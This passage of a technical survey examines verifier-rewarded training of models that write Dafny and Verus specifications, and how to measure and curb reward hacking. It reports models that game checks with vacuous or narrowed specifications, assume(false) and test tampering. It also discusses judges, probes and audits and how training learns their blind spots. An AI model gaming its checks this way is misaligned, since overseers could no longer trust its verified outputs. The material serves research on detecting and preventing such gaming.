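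In a third run, the model could try each task up to four times and saw Dafny's error messages after a failure. A success on attempt $t$ earned $0.75^{\,t-1}$, so earlier successes paid more, and changing the specification or bypassing the proof now cost 0.5. The thesis's abstract summarises the result as an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Those two numbers come from different runs:

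| | Single attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
| Attempts per task | 1 | up to 4 |
| Measure | staged reward | share of tasks verified |
| Before training | 0.003 | 5.4% |
| Best checkpoint | 0.247 | 32.5% |
| Last checkpoint | 0.097 | 31.1% |

The 9.7% is a staged reward of 0.097, not a pass rate. By the calculation used for the first run, that reward is compatible with any verified share from zero to 9.7%. Tan also warns in the discussion that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed together. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the third run is the better measure of what training achieved.

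The error messages contributed little. In the validation logs, 90 of 320 episodes ended in a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first attempt. In 293 of the 558 training episodes where the first attempt failed, the model's later answers shrank to empty or nearly empty code.

The partial credit may have encouraged this. In one example, an empty method body compiled and so qualified for the 0.1 credit. A serious repair can introduce a compilation error and earn nothing. Suppose a serious second attempt verifies 2.5% of the time, about the rate at which the logged training episodes recovered from a failure, and compiles without verifying 60% of the time. Its average reward would be about 0.08, less than that of an empty body that compiles. This explanation is a guess, since Tan does not propose it and some of the empty answers failed to compile.

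## Self-improvement on Verus when models supply the specifications

Tan could draw on more than two thousand Dafny tasks. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, is newer and has much less training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, counted fewer than 500 Verus-verified Rust files on GitHub. Several projects have made up for the shortage through self-improvement, in which they filter a model's outputs and train its next version on those that pass. The model often writes the specifications too, so the filter also influences what kind of specification the next version writes.

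Verus specifications use `requires` and `ensures` much as Dafny's do, and an SMT solver again does most of the proving. But ordinary Rust integers have a fixed size, so the proof must also show that arithmetic cannot overflow. One function in Chen and colleagues' benchmark adds 4 to every element of a list of 32-bit integers. Verus can accept it only if a precondition keeps every element at or below $2^{31}-5$. The proof would also succeed with a limit of 100, and tests with small numbers would not reveal that this limit is too low.

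### How a filter exerts pressure

Suppose a share $w$ of a model's outputs have weak specifications, and the filter accepts these at a rate $p_w$ and all other outputs at a rate $p_o$. If the next model reproduces the mix it was trained on, its share $w'$ satisfies

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{p_w}{p_o}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Each round multiplies the odds that an output is vacuous by the same factor. If 1% of outputs are vacuous at first, and the filter accepts 95% of those and 50% of the rest, the vacuous share grows to 6.5% after three rounds and 86% after ten.

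Rewarding proof success favours the same outputs as filtering for it, but usually acts faster. Reinforcement learning updates a model hundreds of times and makes failed answers less likely, whereas filtered training typically runs for a few rounds and only copies successes. If the filter uses a cutoff, training copies a specification that barely passes as readily as a perfect one.

Verifier acceptance can also select for better specifications. In the Verus study by Wang and colleagues, Verus could prove 46.8% of the specifications in accepted files equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% in files that failed at the proof stage. Only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files (1.5%) had a provably vacuous specification. A model that misunderstands a task probably tends to get both the specification and the proof wrong, so a first round of filtering may do more good than harm. But the comparison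 mixes easy and hard tasks and doesn't show whether the looser of two specifications for the same task passes more often.

### SAFE: tests as a filter on specifications

Chen and colleagues' system, SAFE, started from 45,395 small Rust functions. GPT-4o rewrote 21,398 of them in the part of Rust that Verus supports and wrote specifications from each function's code and description. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model, DeepSeekCoder, on the accepted specifications and had it write new ones for all the functions, over two rounds.

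To score a specification, SAFE turns each test into a proof obligation, using the technique Lahiri introduced for Dafny. It replaces the function's body with statements that fix the inputs and the output. Here is that format applied to `Max`, with the weak specification and a wrong output:

```
fn max(a: Vec<i32>, m: i32)
    ensures forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> m >= a[k],
{
    assume(a@ =~= seq![3, 1, 4, 1, 5]);
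    assume(m == 100);
    assert(a[0] == 3);   // and so on for each element
}
```

Verus should accept this function, which means the specification allows 100. SAFE tested each specification on about five correct input-output pairs and 20 altered ones. It kept up to three specifications per function, each of which had to allow at least 80% of the correct pairs and reject at least 60% of the altered ones.

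The first threshold is below 100% because GPT wrote some of the tests and may have made mistakes. Chen and colleagues set the second low because they wanted practice material for a model that writes proofs, and complete specifications would have been too hard to prove early on.

As with SpecRL's spectests, a false specification can get full marks on the altered pairs. The first threshold removes such specifications, which form a large cluster in Chen and colleagues' plot of the scores. Specifications with missing requirements pass the thresholds more easily. The shared-elements specification that allows missing elements scored exactly 0.6, SAFE's cutoff, in Lahiri's test. Chen and colleagues use a Verus version of this specification to illustrate their scoring.

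Specifications with narrow preconditions can also pass the filter. If the `requires` clauses stay in place during scoring, every proof about an input they exclude succeeds. Suppose an otherwise exact specification excludes two of the five tested inputs, and each input has four altered outputs. The specification then allows all the correct pairs and rejects 12 of the 20 altered ones, which is just enough to pass.

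In the second half of SAFE, the model learned to prove that programs meet the selected specifications. The next table shows its results, in percent, on VerusBench, a set of 139 tasks with human-written specifications.

| Model | Verified programs after the preceding round | One attempt | Ten attempts, each with ten repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, long prompt | – | 25.9 | – |
| Round 1 | 3,673 | 32.4 | 41.7 |
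| Round 2 | 8,368 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| Round 3 | 9,706 | 43.2 | 70.5 |

These figures measure proof writing, not specification writing. The only round-by-round evidence about specifications is the number selected by the filter, which rose from 16,530 to 19,017 and reflects only the filter's own criteria.

SAFE also provides little evidence about how proof success affects specifications. Chen and colleagues kept only the specifications in the first batch that GPT-4o had proved. After that, they trained the specification writer on every specification that passed the tests, whether or not a proof followed.

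In an ablation of the filter, Chen and colleagues repeated the last round of training with proofs for specifications drawn at random from all those the model had written. Proof accuracy with one attempt fell from 43.2% to 30.2%. One unfiltered specification, for a greatest common divisor function, required only that the result be positive, and its proof just repeated the precondition as a loop invariant. Part of the drop may be due to having less training data, because a random sample also contains false specifications, which yield no proofs.

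### AlphaVerus: what happened without a filter

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. It added accepted translations to later prompts as examples, so the model could copy its earlier successes even though its weights were never updated.

A translation had to pass three checks besides verification by Verus. Simple rules rejected `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and similar tricks. A language model compared the translation with the Dafny original. An "exploit model" received only the specification and tried to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of its 32 attempts verified, the pipeline discarded the translation.

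For `Max` in Rust, returning the largest 32-bit integer satisfies the weak specification, and returning `a[0]` satisfies one that only requires the result to be an element of a non-empty array. Neither program satisfies the exact specification. But the exploit model would not detect a precondition that is too narrow, since the remaining inputs still require a real program. It would also reject a good specification whose legitimate solution is simple.

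Aggarwal and colleagues removed all three checks in a run on 100 programs. At first a single translation used `assume(false)`, but the model soon used it in every program, and the number of correct translations levelled off. When the researchers blocked these tricks, the model found others, including trivial specifications and a rarely used setting that permits infinite loops. This is direct evidence that copying accepted outputs can spread reward hacking even without training the weights. The evidence is weaker for specifications, because the plotted counts are for `assume(false)` and the trivial specifications appear only as examples. The experiment also can't show which of the three checks was needed.

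### Propose, Solve, Verify: a model that sets its own tasks

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) started from 274 of the AlphaVerus translations and had one model, the proposer, write more specifications. A second model, the solver, then tried to write a verified program for each. The solver was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on its own verified solutions. Wilf and colleagues changed only the examples in the proposer's prompt and did not train it.

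The solver attempted each specification ten times, and its success rate determined the difficulty label: easy at 80% or above, medium from 20% to below 80%, hard above zero but below 20%, and impossible at zero. The proposer received three labelled examples of each difficulty and had to produce new specifications at a requested difficulty, with equal numbers at each of the four levels.

The training set kept at most one solution per specification, which limits how far it skews towards easy specifications. With a single attempt each, a specification that the solver proves 95% of the time would be 19 times as likely to enter the training data as one it proves 5% of the time. With ten attempts each and at most one solution kept, it would be only about 2.5 times as likely.

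This table gives the percentage of single attempts that verified. The first column covers the seed tasks, and the other two cover benchmarks that the solver did not train on.

| Version | Seed tasks | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions to seed tasks only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Without verification of solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
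| With fixed examples in the proposer's prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

Verification was by far the most important component. Without it, the solver trained on all its outputs, right or wrong, and the invented tasks brought no benefit. Removing the difficulty labels reduced performance much less, perhaps because they controlled difficulty only loosely. The average success rate was 55% for specifications requested as easy and 36% for those requested as hard.

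The benchmark specifications came from outside the loop, so the solver could not have improved its scores by loosening them. The gains show that the invented specifications were useful practice on average, but some of them could still have been empty.

Wilf and colleagues do not report how many of the invented specifications were trivial, contradictory or too narrow, or whether the number grew. Their validity check cannot detect these faults. It catches syntax and type errors, but it marks the function so that Verus accepts the specification without examining the body. Wilf and colleagues say the check also establishes logical consistency, but a precondition that no input satisfies would pass.

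The later steps treat each kind of faulty specification differently. With a contradictory precondition, almost any program verifies, so the specification counts as easy, enters the training data and can serve as an example of an easy task. A trivial postcondition has much the same effect. A postcondition that no output can satisfy yields no solutions and counts as impossible, so it never reaches the solver's training data but can still appear in the proposer's prompt. Requests for medium and hard tasks discourage vacuous specifications, which rarely have a low success rate. Nothing in the loop distinguishes a narrow precondition from a legitimate one.

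Wilf and colleagues call formal verification a "non-exploitable" signal. The description is fair for the solver, provided its programs cannot contain `assume(false)`, but it doesn't cover the specifications. A solver can do exactly what a specification requires and learn very little, as with the weak tasks in Tan's run.

### VeruSyn: 6.9 million verified programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* used thousands of invented tasks. VeruSyn, the pipeline in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), produced 6.9 million verified programs. The pipeline started with a Llama model fine-tuned on SAFE's data. In one mode, the model wrote programs, specifications and proofs from scratch until 95% of its latest 500 outputs were duplicates. In the other, it wrote thousands of variations on examples by Verus experts. The pipeline removed duplicates, kept what Verus accepted and tried to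 repair the rest. It then trained a new generator on the results and repeated the process. According to *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026), about 5.7 million of the final examples were written directly and 1.2 million came from repairs.

Of these projects, VeruSyn comes closest to filtering a model's own specifications by proof success alone, because it doesn't score specification strength. The generator was retrained only once on its own output, which limits how far weak specifications could have spread.

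The researchers removed the proofs from 2,000 programs chosen at random from the data and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write new ones. It succeeded on 871, or 44%, in a single try. A program that verifies without any proof annotations should be among the successes, so such programs probably make up less than half of the data. This doesn't show how many specifications are weak, because a program with an empty postcondition may still need a difficult proof that its arithmetic never overflows.

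### How well models write Verus specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures specification writing directly, using 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. An agent reads the problem description and writes a precondition and a postcondition, which must give the right verdict on every hidden test. The researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust, so the tests can run even when the solver cannot decide them.

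Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each agent had a budget of $2.50 per task. Stronger models have come out since these spring 2026 tests, so the best current systems probably score higher.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. These hacks supply invalid inputs and realistic wrong outputs. When the researchers counted only the tests that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to succeed on 76.6% of tasks, almost 19 points above its real score. The errors included missing guarantees about the input, postconditions that allowed wrong answers and postconditions that rejected right ones. Difficulty with the underlying problem does not explain most of these errors. The model wrote faulty specifications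 for 187 problems that have a single correct output per input, yet it could solve 153 of them in Python. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

The hacks also help with overspecification, which tests based on a single program's outputs cannot expose. Wang and colleagues deliberately made 72 postconditions too strong, and their tests caught none of them, because the program that Verus had accepted still satisfied each one. When a hack fails and the attacked program returns an answer that the problem's Codeforces checker accepts, Agarwal and colleagues add that answer to the outputs that a specification must accept. A specification that allows only one answer can then fail if some contestant's program returned a different valid one.

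### Specification strength as a reinforcement-learning reward

None of these Verus projects put specification strength into a reinforcement-learning reward. SAFE, VeruSyn and *Propose, Solve, Verify* fine-tune on accepted outputs, and AlphaVerus changes only its prompts. Wilf and colleagues avoided methods such as GRPO because Verus sometimes fails to prove a correct program, and these methods would then make the model less likely to produce it. They left reinforcement learning to future work.

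The AlphaVerus experiment suggests that a model trained by reinforcement learning against an unguarded verifier would quickly find `assume(false)`, since a model found it even without weight updates. The filtering runs are a poorer guide to the effects of a strength reward. SAFE's score could serve as one with little change, but the incentive would be different. The filter treats a specification that rejects 60% of the altered outputs the same as one that rejects them all, whereas a proportional reward, like SpecRL's, would increase with every further rejection. The projects that trained a specification writer did not measure each round's specifications against an independent standard, so their results cannot show whether a rising strength score would mean better specifications.

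## How to check for and limit loss of specification quality during training

Most of the material needed to check specifications against an independent standard during training has to exist before training begins. One workable procedure is to score deliberately bad specifications in advance, log an independent measure during training, and have experts read outputs at checkpoints. None of the runs described so far did all three.

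### Scoring bad specifications before training

Reward designers can write some bad specifications and run them through the complete scoring program, including its safeguards. Each should score lower than an honest attempt that fails to verify, even though an unproved specification is of little use. Most honest attempts fail early in training, and when all the honest answers in a group have failed, GRPO reinforces any bad specification that scored higher.

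The table applies the test to SpecRL's reward without its safeguards, assuming that Dafny accepts every specification except the last.

| Type | Specification | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | `Max` with `ensures a.Length >= 0` | 0.50 |
| Narrowed | `Max` with `requires a.Length == 1` and `ensures m == a[0]` | 0.50 |
| Test-listing | `Max` with the two-clause list of tested cases | 1.00 |
| Restated | A faulty `Max` that skips the last element, described exactly | 1.00 |
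| Overspecified | `Find` with the clause that requires the first match | 1.00 |
| Honest failure | Exact specification of `Max`, one invariant missing | 0.20 |

All five bad specifications score higher than the honest failure. Huang and colleagues' safeguard would change the first result only if it detected that `a.Length >= 0` is trivial. The restated and overspecified examples belong in the set only if specifications are judged against the user's request.

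Changing the reward's weights cannot fix the ranking as long as verified answers score higher than unverified ones. The scorer needs a separate check that detects the fault and lowers the reward, as *AuXSpec* does when it gives a tautology 0.1 and a failed test 0.2. This penalty should apply only to specifications that a user would be better off without. The weak specification of `Max` is incomplete but true and useful, and scoring it below a failed proof would discourage a reasonable intermediate step.

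The test set also needs good specifications, or a scorer that rejects everything would pass. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests its checker with altered versions of known correct answers, some still valid and some not. For specifications, reordering the clauses or renaming a bound variable should not change the score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports a checker that accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it could not parse any of them. A specification checker that always times out would also accept no bad specifications.

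Each fault should appear in several forms. When the same paper rewrote its wrong answers without changing the underlying trick, the flawed checkers accepted about as many as before.

A short pilot run can provide information that scoring alone cannot. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which type of failure a reward would produce by auditing the checker and running a pilot to measure how often the reward reached its maximum. A low initial rate of bad specifications is less reassuring. *SimHack*, a study of 325 coding runs by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), found that models that initially cheated more often did not always reach widespread cheating sooner.

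### What to log during training

The training log should show the rewarded score beside at least one measure built by a different method, using the same prompts each time. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fixed set of 300 prompts per subject every 25 steps. Rewards alone are not enough because they do not separate correct answers from wrong ones that the checker accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a case in which, for this reason, one training record fits several different histories of correctness.

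Checks of specification quality should include wrong outputs from a different source than SpecRL's, which come from a language model that alters correct outputs. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had three language models write solutions to LeetCode problems and kept the outputs of the buggy solutions, about 68 per problem. It also submitted proposed inputs to LeetCode's judging system, which sorted them into allowed and forbidden, and aimed for 50 of each. These inputs directly test how much a precondition admits. The benchmark's specifications are Python functions, so its tests would need some conversion for Dafny or Lean. It treats any output that differs from the judging system's as wrong, so it would not expose overspecification.

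Clause counts, specification length and the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits are easy to record. The similarity of outputs from one checkpoint to the next, which Tan logged, is also easy to record. None of these signals is conclusive.

| Change during training | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded score rises, outside measure falls | Gaming of the reward | Harder tasks have entered the accepted set |
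| Rewarded score rises, outside measure is flat | Gains limited to the reward's own tests | The outside measure is near its ceiling |
| More clauses, but no more wrong outputs rejected | Tautologies used as filler | The clauses cover behaviour the tests omit |
| Length grows with the number of tested inputs | A list of tested cases | Complicated tasks have more tests |
| Outputs become short and alike | Trivial specifications | The model has found a concise correct form |
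| Precondition admits fewer valid inputs | Narrowing | Some "valid" inputs break a real requirement |

The share of accepted outputs with faulty specifications can rise during training even if the model has improved on every program. This can happen when the model at first verifies only easy programs and later verifies some hard ones, because its specifications for the hard programs will probably have more faults. Comparing two checkpoints only on the programs accepted at both removes this effect.

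A gap between two checkers' scores can also come from ordinary mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems that each have an exploitable checker and a secure one, and uses the difference between their scores as a running measure of cheating. Many of the gaps came from honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker's tests missed. A missing condition in a specification may likewise be an ordinary mistake. The specification is still bad, but the reward is a likely cause if such faults become more common as it rises, while more training may be enough if they slowly become rarer.

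EleutherAI also proposes adding "canaries", problems that are easy to cheat on, to the evaluation set. For specifications, a canary could be a task with a single visible test and a general postcondition that is hard to write. A model that has learned to list tested cases in its specifications would probably do so first on these tasks.

### Expert review and sample size

Experts should read a random sample of accepted outputs from training checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each output or how it scored. The sample should include outputs from before reinforcement learning, which the expert review in *AuXSpec* lacked.

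Small samples miss large changes. Let $p_1$ be the faulty share at one checkpoint and $p_2$ the share at a later one. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the review needs about this many outputs from each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket is $0.0475 + 0.0900 = 0.1375$ and the denominator is 0.0025. Their ratio is 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 outputs per checkpoint. Reading them at five minutes each takes roughly 36 hours. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 outputs, and detecting a rise to 20% takes about 70. With 50 outputs per checkpoint, a faulty share that started at 5% would have to reach about 24% to be detected equally reliably.

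Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number of outputs to check. If 7% of prompts go from a good specification to a faulty one and 2% go the other way, the faulty share again rises from 5% to 10%, and a paired test needs about 280 prompts. Several answers to one prompt do not count as independent outputs, because they tend to share the same misunderstanding.

Reviewers also miss faults, as Lahiri's mislabelled Dafny specifications showed. Adding known bad specifications to the sample makes it possible to measure how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch 80% of faulty outputs, a rise in the fault rate from 5% to 10% will appear as a rise from 4% to 8%, and detecting it will require a larger sample of about 550 outputs per checkpoint.

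### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

When the log or the review reveals a fault, one option is to detect it automatically and change how training treats the flagged answers. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary code. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a known loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its program with one that always passed.

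In a preliminary 2025 comparison, the same researchers tested penalties, which lower the reward of a flagged answer, against screening, which leaves the answer out of the update. They ran each setting three times. With an exact detector, both methods kept cheating below 1% without reducing coding ability, compared with 79% cheating without a detector. With inaccurate detectors, penalties also lowered the reward of answers that didn't cheat, so at equal detector accuracy, screening left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at coding. But cheating rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and only one of the penalty runs. Screening can remove so much of a batch that the few cheating answers it misses dominate the update.

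The 2025 comparison also included inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model to cheat during training and drop the request afterwards. They hope the model will then cheat only when asked. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with almost as much as before.

Penalties worked less well in Wong and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which used ten runs per setting. Most runs still ended in cheating when the penalty came from a language-model judge or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. This is consistent with the earlier success with a probe, because the earlier probe had been trained on examples of this loophole and this one had not. A later probe trained on such examples also suppressed cheating.

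The judges' and probes' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked. Artificial detectors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as, or better than, realistic detectors of similar or higher accuracy. A model can learn which answers a judge tends to miss, unless the errors are random. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarises other work that also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones.

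The variation between runs is a concern for research on specifications, where many comparisons rest on one run per setting. If a reward leads to gaming in a third of runs, a set of three runs will show no gaming about 30% of the time, and a set of ten less than 2% of the time.

The results with exact detectors apply best to specification faults that software can establish, such as edited code, an `assume` statement or a postcondition that the verifier proves true for every output. Detecting overspecification or a misreading of the request usually requires a judge, and judges make systematic errors. The required detection rate also depends on how much reward an undetected fault earns. If SpecRL gave zero reward to detected faults, the detector would have to catch more than 60% of verified vacuous specifications to bring their average reward below the 0.20 given for an honest failure. For specifications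 that list tested cases, it would have to catch more than 80%.

Inoculation prompting transfers least well to specification writing, because it would mean asking a model for empty specifications throughout training, which gives it little practice at writing good ones.

### Countdown-Code and the data used before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a number puzzle whose true reward is as easy to compute as its imperfect proxy. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file and can tamper with either. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle.

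In one experiment, models were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions involved cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, but with it, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers in the final evaluation.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero and gave the highest true reward of any remedy, about 0.78. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept cheating below 20%, and the true reward continued to improve. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also reduced cheating, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording.

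Researchers who work on specifications often select fine-tuning data in a similar way. Yan and colleagues, for example, kept the programs that Dafny accepted. Checking this data once for bad specifications takes far less compute than checking every training answer, and it could also show whether fine-tuning caused the tautologies in Re:Form. The 1.2% figure does not apply here, though, because a specification can be slightly too weak, whereas tampering with a file is a distinct act. Nobody has measured how much weakness in the data is enough to affect the specifications a model writes.

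### Using an expensive check on some of the answers

Some checks, such as the proof in *AuXSpec* that two postconditions agree, are too slow to run on every answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried running a stronger check on only some of the answers that had passed a weak one. If a pass earns $a$ and an ordinary failure earns $b$, an answer that the stronger check identifies as a hack earns $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it.

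One way to limit cheating is to check the prompts with the fewest passing answers first. In a group of 16, a passing answer has a GRPO advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one and 0.97 if eight pass, so a false pass does the most damage when the other answers fail. With a third of the passing answers checked, this order cut cheating to nearly zero in all three runs on Wong and colleagues' coding task. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left cheating at 36–52%. When caught answers earned only $b$, choosing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than choosing at random.

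A similar scheme could suit specifications, because a vacuous one often passes where honest attempts fail. In SpecRL, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.20$, a specification caught by the stronger check would earn -0.60. But Li and colleagues assume that this check is reliable. A failed proof does not show that a specification is faulty, so the penalty should apply only when a proof or counterexample shows that it is.

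### Early stopping, KL penalties, refreshed tests and rotated measures

Early stopping works only if the outside measure shows the decline in time. Deng and colleagues define the onset of cheating as the step at which the model cheats in at least half of its answers. The onset came at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe, so a stopping point that is safe in one run may be too late in the next. It came earlier with more answers per prompt. It also came earlier when easy problems were put first, although Wong and colleagues found less cheating when the whole training set was easier.

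The best stopping point also depends on the measure. AuXSpec's run without judges peaked on its own test set 25 steps before it peaked on Verina without visible tests. Anyone who picks a checkpoint because it scored highest on a measure should report the final result on fresh tasks, because the highest score is always partly due to chance.

A KL penalty discourages all drift from the starting model, whether good or bad. Suppose 1% of a model's initial answers are vacuous, and training makes it write only those. The divergence is about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With a weight of 0.001, the default in Deng and colleagues' runs, the penalty would be less than 0.005 if applied once per answer, while SpecRL's reward for verification is 0.30. A weight of 0.065 would cancel that reward. But if strong specifications started at one answer in a thousand, training the model to write only those would then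 incur an even larger penalty, about 0.45. Wong and colleagues' models learned to cheat despite a KL penalty. Deng and colleagues varied the penalty's strength but do not report the effect.

Refreshing the tests counters memorised lists, but new tests from the same generator have the same blind spots. Rotating the reward among several judges or test generators should help only if their errors differ. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. No reported run has tested rotation for specifications.

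### Replacing an audit that becomes a reward

Once a measure that detects faulty specifications is added to the reward, the model can learn to exploit its errors, so the measure no longer shows how common the faults are. Suppose 10% of accepted specifications are faulty and an audit detects four fifths of those, giving a measured rate of 8%. After the audit is added to the reward, the kinds of fault it detects may disappear while the kinds it misses grow from 2% to 12% of accepted specifications. The measured rate would then be zero, although more specifications are faulty than before. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their stronger check, since training on it would push the model toward faults the check misses.

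Using a measure to filter training data or choose checkpoints also causes a Goodhart effect, though a milder one than using it as a reward. At least one audit should therefore not influence any decision until the end. A reviewer can ask which measures influenced the reward, the data, the stopping point or the choice between runs, and treat only the others as independent.

The replacement audit has to come from different material. If outputs of buggy programs move from SpecRL's audit into its reward, another batch of outputs from the same three models would be a weak audit. Failed attacks from programming contests, which also reveal valid alternative answers, would be a better one.
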